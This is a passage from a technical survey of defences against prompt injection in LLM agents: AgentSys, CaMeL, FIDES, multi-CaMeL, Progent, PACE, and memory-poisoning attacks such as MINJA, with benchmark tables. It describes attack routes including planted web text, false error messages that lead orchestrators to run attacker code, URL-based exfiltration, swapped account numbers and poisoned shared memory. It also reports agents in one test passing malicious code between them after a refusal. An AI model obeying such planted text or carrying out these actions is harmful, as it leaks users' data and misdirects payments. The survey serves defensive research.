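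To save effort, the validator checks only calls to tools that might change something outside the agent, for example by sending a message, buying something or writing to a file. An LLM sorts the tools into these "commands" and read-only "queries" in advance, and treats doubtful ones as commands. In the example, the validator would check the email but not the worker's lookup of the order history. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by putting it into the address of a web page it requests. If the browser counts as a query tool, a hijacked worker could send out the order history this way unchecked.

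The validator's inputs are not quite as trustworthy as Wen and colleagues suggest, because a hijacked worker writes the arguments of the call it proposes. An attacker could therefore pass instructions to the validator through the subject line of an email, though this is a much narrower channel than a whole web page. The validator comes fairly close to what Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*. They accept that some security decisions need an LLM, but argue that it should receive only narrow, structured material and answer a narrow question.

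### Persistence in the context

In an ordinary agent, the context after each round consists of the previous context plus the latest decision, tool call and result. Text that the agent reads in the first round is therefore still there for every later decision. Wen and colleagues call this attack persistence. They measured it on undefended AgentDojo runs by the round in which the planted text first appeared:

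| Planted text first read in | Two-call tasks | Three-call tasks | Four-call tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 15.87% | 40.26% | 60.53% |
| Round 2 | 0.00% | 35.00% | 15.38% |
| Round 3 | – | 0.00% | 5.88% |
| Round 4 | – | – | 0.00% |

They don't name the model for this measurement, though their other analyses of task length used GPT-4o-mini.

The pattern fits an account in which each step gives planted text another chance to take effect, but repeated chances alone would not produce such a steep rise. If the agent obeyed the text with the same independent probability *q* at each later call, text with *m* calls still to come would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. With *q* estimated from round 3 of the four-call tasks, where one call remains, the formula gives about 11% for round 2 and 17% for round 1, while the observed rates are 15.38% and 60.53%.

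Some of the difference may come from how Wen and colleagues grouped the runs. They appear to have sorted existing test cases by where the planted text appeared, so the tasks differ between cells, and some cells may be small (5.88% is what one success in 17 would give). The zero at the foot of each column is odd, because an agent that reads planted text in its last planned call can still obey it by making another call. If the column headings count the calls the agent actually made while under attack, a success in the final round is impossible by definition, and successful attacks would have lengthened the runs and moved them into columns further to the right. The data are suggestive, but isolating the effect of persistence would require planting the same text at different rounds of the same task.

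### Results on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.66% to 0.78%. Attacked utility rose from 48.27% to 52.87% and benign utility from 63.54% to 64.36%. On Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate with AgentSys was 4.25%. Wen and colleagues also ran AgentDojo with five other models. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the undefended agent and the second is for AgentSys. The last column is calculated from their percentages for the four settings.

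| Model | Attack success | Benign utility | Tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.66% → 0.78% | 63.54% → 64.36% | 66 → 64 |
| GPT-4o | 51.68% → 2.54% | 70.86% → 76.68% | 67 → 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.79% → 0.28% | 84.75% → 74.87% | 82 → 72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.84% → 1.15% | 86.31% → 84.12% | 86 → 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.90% → 4.08% | 74.49% → 72.68% | 69 → 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.11% → 3.45% | 38.15% → 26.40% | 38 → 21 |

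The last column matters because Wen and colleagues claim that AgentSys slightly improves benign utility. Their overall figures are plain averages of the four settings, although workspace has 40 of the 97 tasks and banking only 16. If every task counts equally, the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent completes two more tasks than AgentSys does. That difference is probably noise, but it doesn't support the claimed improvement. Only GPT-4o shows a clear gain.

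The attack figures have a smaller problem of the same sort. With GPT-4o-mini in the workspace setting, the undefended attack success rate of 17.92% matches 43 of 240 cases, while the AgentSys rate of 0.36% matches 2 of 560. Wen and colleagues seem to have used two versions of the benchmark. The difference in versions can't explain the overall drop, because in the Slack setting, where both rates cover 105 cases, successful attacks fell from 60 to none.

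The result for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, is the most relevant today. It resisted most of these attacks without a defence. AgentSys stopped nearly all the rest, but the agent completed ten fewer ordinary tasks. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. A firm whose agent can send money might accept it, while one that uses the agent to sort public documents probably wouldn't. The test also used fixed attack texts rather than adaptive attacks.

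### What isolation does by itself

Wen and colleagues then removed parts of AgentSys, again with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Version | Benign utility | Attacked utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% |
| Isolation only | 56.10% | 52.61% | 2.19% |
| Validator and sanitizer, no isolation | 62.49% | 50.19% | 8.62% |
| Isolation and validator, no sanitizer | 57.66% | 52.53% | 1.54% |
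| Isolation, with every result sanitized | 50.85% | 53.16% | 0.18% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% |

Isolation provides most of the protection against attacks. Alone, it reduces the attack success rate to 2.19%, compared with 8.62% when the validator and sanitizer are used on an agent with an ordinary growing context. Sanitizing every result gives the lowest attack success rate but lowers benign utility by more than 13 points compared with the full system, presumably because the sanitizer deletes information the agent needs.

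Isolation alone gives lower benign utility than no defence, which is harder to explain. Wen and colleagues say that a short, clean context helps the model concentrate, but the isolation-only version has the same kind of context. Adding the validator and sanitizer restores about eight points, even though these runs contain nothing malicious to catch. One possible reason is that workers sometimes take actions nobody asked for, such as sending a message when they should only have extracted an address. The validator would block such an action, and the retry would give the worker another chance to fill in the fields.

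Some evidence suggests that isolation helps with longer tasks. The paper's introduction reports the undefended agent's utility as 44.46% on short tasks (up to three tool calls) and 19.08% on longer ones. These figures add up to the overall utility of 63.54%, so they are each group's contribution to the total and not its success rate. The lower figure for long tasks may mostly mean that the benchmark has fewer of them. Systems can still be compared fairly within a group. AgentSys gets 24.58 points from long tasks, against 19.08 for the undefended agent, and 39.78 points from short tasks, against 44.46. On that evidence, it improves utility on long tasks and reduces it on short ones.

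### The gap in the return check

Wen and colleagues write in their abstract that only "schema-validated return values" can reach the main agent. A schema describes the permitted fields and types, so this suggests that software compares each returned object with the intent. The body of the paper describes a weaker check, in which the main agent accepts anything that parses as a JSON object (JSON is a standard text format for named fields and their values). The intent is only a "best-effort" guide for the worker. An object with an extra field, or with a sentence in place of the price, would pass.

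Wen and colleagues tested this channel with an adaptive attack that tries to make the worker add a field of the attacker's own to the returned object. They also used PAIR, a method in which an attacking LLM repeatedly rewrites the planted text after seeing how earlier attempts failed. Both tests used GPT-4o-mini:

| Setting | Standard attack | Added field | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 2.78% | 5.56% | 6.94% |
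| Slack | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.95% |
| Travel | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Workspace | 0.36% | 0.18% | 0.36% |
| Overall | 0.78% | 1.43% | 2.06% |

Overall attack success rates remain low, but most of the successes are in banking, where PAIR succeeded in 10 of 144 cases. One reason may be that banking agents often have to copy an account number or an amount from a document into a payment, so an attack can succeed by putting a false value in a legitimate field.

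Ordinary software could strictly check field names and types with little computation, and this would stop the added field. It would not stop an instruction inside a field that is supposed to contain text. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a name field with an instruction after the name. In the glove firm, the planted text might sit next to the address in `quote_email`. It would then enter the orchestrator's context and stay there for the rest of the job, just as it would in an undefended agent. The validator checks only calls made by workers, so it would not stop the email if the orchestrator itself decided to attach the order history.

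Two adaptive attacks on one model are also a limited test. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adapts planted text to whatever defence an agent uses. An LLM reads a ranking of earlier attempts, guesses why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. Its only feedback is how often each attempt succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard detector blocked all the fixed attacks but let through 28% of the adapted ones. Defences that restrict an agent's actions tended to hold up better, which is mildly encouraging for designs like AgentSys.

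Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the text determine which action to take. Suppose the clerk says, "Do whatever the supplier asks new customers to do." The supplier's instructions would then have to reach the orchestrator through a text field, where a type check can't distinguish them from the attacker's.

Open-ended tasks are also difficult because the main agent has to name its fields before it knows what the page contains. AgentDojo hardly tests this. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or security rules along the way. Existing defences performed poorly on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, so the utility figures for AgentSys may not hold for such tasks.

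### Returning numbers and fixed choices

Jacob and colleagues let their quarantined agent return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote in advance, either alone or combined in a larger object. Free text can reach the acting agent only as a placeholder, as in the Dual LLM pattern. They also limit the length of any list of values, since a long enough list of numbers could encode a message.

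In their shopping agent, the quarantined agent turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. An attacker who controls a review can choose among 11 × 11 = 121 results, none of which is a sentence. Software then takes the median of each score, so one dishonest review among many has little effect. A second agent schedules meetings and receives only time slots from a fixed set. A third repairs software and receives a bug category, file numbers and line numbers.

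| Agent and model | Utility, undefended | Utility, restricted | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The zero rates are more convincing than AgentSys's low rates because they follow from the design and don't depend on how well a model resists injected instructions. The drawbacks depend heavily on the task. A scheduling agent needs little beyond time slots, but a bug-fixing agent that receives only line numbers loses much of the bug report's explanation of what went wrong. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to choose the fields for the bug-fixing agent.

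The guarantee covers only instructions, so a quarantined agent that has read planted text can still return a false score or point to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from the attacks they set out to prevent. A placeholder lets the scheduling agent put the meeting's description into the user's calendar without reading it, but the agent also has permission to read the calendar. Unless software continues to hide that description, the planted text could enter the agent's context when the user next schedules a meeting.

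For some jobs, the main agent needs only a yes or no about each file. Willison describes an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) in which an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounting department. A separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only whether it is relevant. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be sent to accounting, but it can't change the answer for any other file or the address the files are sent to.

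The glove firm's request for a quotation falls between these cases. If all the suppliers are on the approved list, a worker can return the supplier's list number and the price, and the orchestrator can look up the address in the firm's own records. But a new supplier's address has to come from the supplier. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) handles such values by having the agent state what data it expects, in what format, and within what logical limits, if any. For example, an email address must be in a valid format, and an age must be between 0 and 120. An LLM then extracts matching values from the tool's output.

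For long texts such as emails, which have no strict format, Yu and colleagues add a second module. It gives the text to an LLM and, if the LLM tries to call a tool, removes the passages responsible. With gpt-oss-120b on AgentDojo, the two modules together cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 26.45% to 0.53%, while benign utility fell from 61.86% to 48.45%. Format rules would remove a sentence hidden beside an address, particularly if ordinary software applied them, but they would let through the attacker's address by itself. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a false address for a payee would get past their defence. To catch it, the firm needs an independent source for the address or a person to check it.

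### Spawned workers and lasting peers

Wen and colleagues tested workers that AgentSys creates for one tool result and then discards. In many agent teams, however, members keep their own contexts and exchange messages until the job ends, as the glove firm's original research worker does. When it reads the tenth supplier's page, the first page is still in its context, so text planted on the first page could change the prices it reports for the other nine. Keeping those pages out of the orchestrator's context doesn't prevent this, because the planted text stays in the research worker's context. The firm could clear that context after every page, but the worker would then lose what it had learned about the suppliers, which may be why the firm keeps the worker.

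Structured returns are easier to transfer, because an orchestrator can ask a lasting peer to fill in declared fields, and software between the two can reject everything else. This works for replies, but a peer may also need to report something nobody asked about, such as a supplier going out of business, and no agent will have declared fields for that message. The developer could define permitted message forms in advance, at least for routine events. Agents that review one another's drafts or argue about a plan need prose, however, and Willison warns that when models are chained, output from a model that has read untrusted text may pass an injection on to the next.

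Validation would also be harder. In AgentSys, the validator compares a worker's call with one user's original request. A long-lived office worker may serve several clerks at once and take most of its instructions from other agents. If the validator checked calls against those instructions, an attacker who had already influenced the orchestrator could make the harmful email match what the office worker had been told to send. The validator would need each clerk's original request and a reliable record of which request each action belongs to.

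The closest evidence on long-lived agents is Lee and Tiwari's experiment with self-copying text, in which restricting how much of the message history each agent saw made the attack about 20% less successful. In AgentSys, isolation alone cut attack success by more than 90%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models, attacks and tasks all differ, but Lee and Tiwari's agents still sent each other free text, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

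## Fixing the plan before untrusted data is read

AgentSys limits what a worker can report, but its main agent still decides what to do next after each report. An attacker who can influence that decision may not need to control any worker. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes data from metadata in an agent's report. Data is the content itself, such as the text of a file. Metadata describes how the work is going, and includes error messages and progress notes. An orchestrator needs metadata to recover when a step fails, but an attacker can plant false metadata in a file or web page.

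In their attack, the user asks a team to open a page or file whose text poses as an error report. The worker that reads it passes the error on to the orchestrator, which tries to fix the problem by having another worker run the attacker's program. The program gives the attacker remote control of the machine. In computer security, a trusted component that misuses its authority on an outsider's behalf has long been called a confused deputy. The orchestrator is one here because, although the attacker cannot give it orders, it trusts its workers' reports and has the authority to get code run.

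Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks for building agent teams (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with four models from 2024. The table gives the attack success rates for text planted on a web page, with 60 attempts per cell.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
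| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

(The paper's averages for each orchestrator, 45% to 64%, do not all match the means of these cells.) Older injection texts succeeded in at most 1% of attempts. When a user directly asked teams using GPT-4o to run such a program, they never ran it and refused 72% of the time. A model's training to refuse harmful requests therefore did little to protect the team. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program, so the file-reading agent wrote one itself, with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

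The Round-Robin team calls its agents in a fixed order, yet it did no better than the teams whose orchestrator chooses the next agent. The agent that runs code gets a turn in every round, and it can see part of what the others have written. A plan meant to stop this attack must therefore also fix what each agent does in its turn.

### A program written from the request alone

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns the user's request into a complete program before any tool runs. It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern. The privileged LLM sees only the request and trusted information such as descriptions of the tools, and it writes the program in a restricted form of Python. For the glove job, the program might look like this:

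```
best = None
for url in supplier_urls:
    page = open_page(url)
    offer = quarantined_llm("price and quotation address", page)
    if best is None or offer.price < best.price:
        best = offer
send_email(to=best.address, body=QUOTATION_REQUEST)
```

An interpreter runs the program and, like Willison's controller, calls the tools and keeps each page out of the privileged LLM's context. The program calls the quarantined LLM like a function, giving it a page and getting back a price and an address. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), planted text that reaches this model can only change the value of a variable. A supplier's page can influence which supplier is chosen, because the program compares prices. It cannot make the team email the order history, because no line of the program opens that file.

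*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, such as the two outcomes of the `if` above, but it cannot add a branch.

Control-flow integrity does not keep secrets safe. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers an email using the user's private notes. The quarantined LLM reads both the notes and the email, and planted text in the email gets it to copy the notes into the reply. The agent then sends the reply, as the plan specifies.

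CaMeL's interpreter therefore also records where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from several inputs inherits the restrictions on all of them. Before each tool call, a policy (a short Python function) inspects these records and allows or refuses the call. In the email example, the reply inherits the restrictions on the private notes, so the interpreter refuses to send it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that this protection holds whatever the quarantined LLM does, as long as the attacker cannot see the arguments of refused calls. An attacker who can see them can read the notes in the refused reply.

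*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises the CaMeL paper's own results. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

That threat model excludes planted text that only produces a misleading summary for the user to read. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two ways to leak information past CaMeL's checks. One relies on an indirect dependency between values, an implicit flow of the kind Denning described. In the other, the attacker triggers an error, and whether the program stops reveals something about a private value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists error handling among the weaknesses that CaMeL inherits from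 Python, and recommends a purpose-built language with the labels in its type system.

### Labels checked at every call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design whose planner chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, without needing a complete program in advance. FIDES tries to keep untrusted text from affecting those choices. It labels each piece of data for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (the set of people who may read it). Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read every source may read it.

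Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates this with a user called Alex, whose mailbox contains sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. A reply that draws on both has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. This prevents a leak even though Marco's email contains no injected instructions.

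The planner's context has a label too. When a tool returns something less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask a quarantined LLM about it. It can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, and the rules may block later actions. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

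- A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to call the tool and all its arguments are trusted.
- A tool may send data through a channel only if readers(channel) ⊆ readers(data), meaning that everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo and excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected goals. FIDES, which hides data in variables, carried out 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. An ordinary agent under the same rules also carried out none, so the rules alone were enough to stop these attacks. Hiding data in variables let the agent complete more tasks under the rules. The table shows benign utility, with the last column calculated from the percentages.

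| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 79 |
| GPT-4o, rules only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 40 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50 |
| o1, no rules | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 78 |
| o1, rules only | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44 |
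| o1, FIDES with rules | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60 |

According to the paper's introduction, FIDES completes 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1 than a basic planner under the same rules. Compared with an undefended agent, it completes 29 fewer tasks with GPT-4o and 18 fewer with o1. Costa and colleagues intended many of these failures. For example, some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid.

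The perfect security result also depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targets it, so the labels fitted the attacks from the start. A firm has no list of the attacks it will face. In Microsoft's work with GitHub, files from public code repositories count as untrusted and files from private ones as trusted, so planted text that an employee had copied into a private repository would be labelled as trusted. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and FIDES also both assume that the user, the planner's LLM and the tools' code are trustworthy, but a user can unknowingly paste an attacker's text into a request.

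Like CaMeL, FIDES leaves some implicit flows open. Its guarantee covers the data in a tool call, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn a little. Costa and colleagues judge that closing this gap would essentially require banning every publicly visible action once the agent might have read a secret.

Microsoft and GitHub have added an experimental version of the rules to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. Microsoft's Agent Framework also now includes a security module with variables and a quarantined LLM. When a call breaks a rule, the module blocks it or asks a person to approve it.

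### The right payment to the wrong account

Suppose the clerk asks the team to pay the glove supplier's latest invoice, which is on the supplier's website. A correct plan is to open the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. An attacker has replaced the account number on the page with their own, without adding any instructions for a model to follow. The quarantined LLM copies the false number accurately, the program runs as written, and the money goes to the attacker.

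*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a plan takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. Planted text cannot change the subject or body of the outgoing message, and the address remains marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it. The mark does not stop the message by itself, however. A policy has to act on it, and the possible policies for the payment have quite different effects:

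| Policy for the payment | False account number | Genuine number from the same page |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan with no further rule | Goes through | Goes through |
| Private data may go only to permitted readers | Goes through | Goes through |
| The decision to pay must be trusted | Goes through | Goes through |
| The decision and all arguments must be trusted | Blocked | Blocked |
| The decision and the account number must be trusted | Blocked | Blocked |
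| The number must match the firm's own records | Blocked | Goes through if the supplier is on record |

CaMeL solves only part of this problem, though the second row shows why it can seem to solve all of it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that if an attacker alters a recipient's address, CaMeL's policies still block the unauthorised flow of data. That would protect the order history, because the attacker is not among its permitted readers. But a payment can do harm without revealing any private data.

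Costa and colleagues used the rule in the third row for payments in their AgentDojo tests. It checks whether untrusted text influenced the decision to pay but ignores the labels of the arguments, so a false number stored in a variable would apparently pass. Their stricter basic rule would block it, but would also block every legitimate payment to an account number taken from a supplier's page, because the label records where the number came from, not whether it is correct.

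The fifth row follows a compromise that FIDES supports, which is to set different requirements for different arguments. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient for a message while allowing its text to come from the web. For the invoice, the firm could accept the amount from the page but require a trusted account number. The attacker could then inflate the bill but not redirect the money.

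As with the supplier's email address, catching the false account number requires an independent source, such as the firm's own records or, for a new supplier, a phone call. An approval window that only displays the number is a much weaker check, because a false number looks as plausible as a real one. Microsoft suggests that such windows highlight where untrusted data came from, so the clerk would at least know what to verify.

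### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

CaMeL protects a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents to test whether the protection extends to the whole team. An orchestrator could call a database agent and a notification agent, and all three used GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those Triedman and colleagues used. The user asked the team to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained planted text meant to make the team email the same data to an outsider.

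The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original programs. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary, including the planted text, into an instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treats messages from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its privileged LLM read the planted text as a trusted instruction. It then wrote a program with an extra line that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

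They also prove that any team of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if each agent has it individually. The proof makes a mild assumption about the range of requests the agents can handle, and it covers teams in which the agents form a tree, so that each agent except the orchestrator has exactly one parent and only that parent can call it. In the glove firm, this structure would prevent the research worker from calling the office worker directly, but it wouldn't stop the attack, because the orchestrator is allowed to call both and passes the text along.

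Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message from parent to child into two channels. One carries instructions in ordinary language, which must come from trusted sources, and the other carries values derived from untrusted data, along with their security records. The child's privileged LLM reads only the instructions and refers to the values by name, as a single CaMeL agent does with tool results.

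Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran it with five models. The attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Since separate protection stops nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, the main evidence for multi-CaMeL is the attack built to exploit the boundary. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, though the loss is modest with the strongest models. None of these agents had policies on their tool calls, so a false account number could still pass through the data channel into a payment.

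### Plans that have to change

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the same sequence of tool calls works regardless of what the tools return. By their percentages, about 20 of the 97 tasks fail this test, including 9 of 21 in the Slack setting but 2 of 40 in the workspace setting. Some of these tasks need only a branch that a program can include from the start, such as creating a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. A request to complete whatever is due on today's to-do list is harder, because nobody can write the steps before reading the list.

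FIDES handles some of these tasks by letting the planner see a very small answer. The planner asks the quarantined LLM whether the emails include a meeting request and requires a reply of true or false. It then opens only that reply. FIDES adds the type of a value to its label, in the order

bool ⊑ choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text,

where types further to the right can carry more information. A policy can then accept an untrusted true-or-false value in a decision while rejecting untrusted free text. This is a form of endorsement. It leaves the attacker with a single bit, which is too little for an instruction but enough to decide whether a meeting goes into the calendar. Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so the results above do not show how well they work.

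Another approach lets a model revise the rules during the job. In Progent, an LLM uses the user's request to write rules about which tool calls the agent may make, and ordinary software enforces them. The LLM may later widen the rules in response to tool results. DRIFT also allows an agent to replan. This flexibility makes open-ended tasks possible, but the model that revises the rules reads text an attacker may have written, and that text could be enough to get a harmful call approved. The flexibility has also had limited success so far. Narisetty and colleagues note that tests of CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT on the AgentDyn benchmark showed problems with assigning policies and with blocking legitimate work.

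### Attackers who know the rules

Most of the results above come from attacks that existed before the defence did. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study that shows why this is a concern. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for each of twelve published defences that work on the model or the text it reads. Most of these defences had reportedly stopped almost all attacks, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Rules that ordinary software enforces should be harder to defeat, because the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions, but few researchers had tried to defeat them.

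Narisetty and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules. The attack disguised the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step to try to get the LLM to widen the rules to allow it. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the whole experiment three times.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
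|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise also made the planted text less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. They dismiss the rise in the banking success rate as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either standard deviation they report (0.7 and 1.3 points). The percentages correspond to 4 successes in 216 attempts with the standard attack and 8 with the adaptive one, too few to tell whether the rise is real.

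This is weak evidence that Progent is robust. The model is small, the attack used a single template, and nobody tried to reach the attacker's goal using only calls the rules already permitted. Utility under the standard attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, while the number of LLM calls rose about fifteenfold. The study's authors all work for LaunchSafe, which builds its security tools on this kind of enforcement, and the study has not been peer reviewed.

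Evidence on secrecy supports the same conclusion. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) examined a defence that instructs an agent to check for consent whenever somebody requests private information. With this defence, the agent leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of private items under the attacks the defence's designers had considered. Shim and colleagues devised three attacks that don't look like requests for information, such as inviting the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. Leakage rose to between 43.8% and 75.6% because the agent did not recognise that the instruction applied.

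Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, checks every write or share action outside the agent's context, whether or not the agent thinks privacy is at stake. It kept leakage between 0% and 3.3% across eight attacks. Its benign utility was 72.4%, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. An LLM still compares the protected records with the proposed output where necessary, but it does not see the conversation containing the attacker's request. The tests exclude prompt injection, so the results apply to people who manipulate an agent through ordinary requests.

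*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also places the check immediately before a tool runs, and argues that reviewing an agent's tools in advance is often not enough. Its example is an email add-on with code that sends whatever message the model writes and a description that tells the model how to write it. The code is the same in a safe version, whose description asks for a fixed template, and a malicious one, whose description asks for a password from the agent's context. Just before the call, the check can inspect the actual message.

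PACE makes two checks at that point. The first traces where each argument came from and blocks the call if untrusted or secret data could lead to an effect the operator has classed as unsafe. The second compares the call's effects with what the user's authenticated request authorises. The first check should detect that the false account number came from the supplier's page, but the second might approve the payment because the clerk did ask the team to pay the invoice.

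Li and colleagues describe two versions of PACE. In such a disagreement, the version covered by their proofs keeps the block, while the version they tested can restore the blocked call if the second check approves it. Across eight benchmarks and three families of models, the tested version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied in another 14, while utility fell by at most three points. In component tests on 1,167 paired cases, most of the security gain came from the second check.

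In a small adaptive test of PACE, no attack succeeded against any of 30 targets outside the user's authority. If the attempts were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. It is also weak evidence about the invoice case, because paying the supplier is within the clerk's authority and only the account number is wrong.

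## Tracking the origin of long-term memories

CaMeL can trace a false account number to the supplier's web page it came from, but only while the program that read the page is running. If an agent saves the number to long-term memory, the firm may pay the attacker weeks later in a job that opens no web page.

Stored text reaches a later decision in four stages. An agent first writes an entry, often a summary in its own words. The entry stays in the store after the session ends and the agent's context is gone. When a new task begins, retrieval software copies the entries that most resemble the task into an agent's context. The model then reads them alongside the new request, and they can change what it does. An attacker has to be active only during the first stage.

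### Poisoning a store with ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can poison an agent's memory just by asking it questions, without direct access to the memory store. The attack, MINJA, targets an agent that keeps one store for all its users. The agent saves past questions together with its reasoning, and later retrieves the records similar to a new question as worked examples.

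In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about patient A answered from patient B's records. The attacker asks about A and adds a false claim that redirects the agent to B. The agent repeats the redirection in its own reasoning, which goes into the memory store. The attacker then repeats the question, including less of the false claim each time, until the stored question looks ordinary and only the agent's reasoning contains the redirection. When somebody else asks about A, the agent retrieves these stored exchanges and imitates them.

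Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a medical-records agent and a question-answering agent, all running GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the planted records led the agents to produce the attacker's reasoning 76.8% of the time. The attack depends on users sharing a memory store, which Dong and colleagues say is common in existing agent frameworks. If each user had a separate store, the attacker would have to take over the victim's account.

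### When a stored preference chooses the tools

In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and a different kind of harm. In a memory control flow attack, the stored text changes which tools an agent calls, or in what order. They took 36 tools from each of two agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and gave each tool a safe and a risky variant. They stored an instruction that favoured the risky variant, cleared the conversation, and then gave the agent a harmless task.

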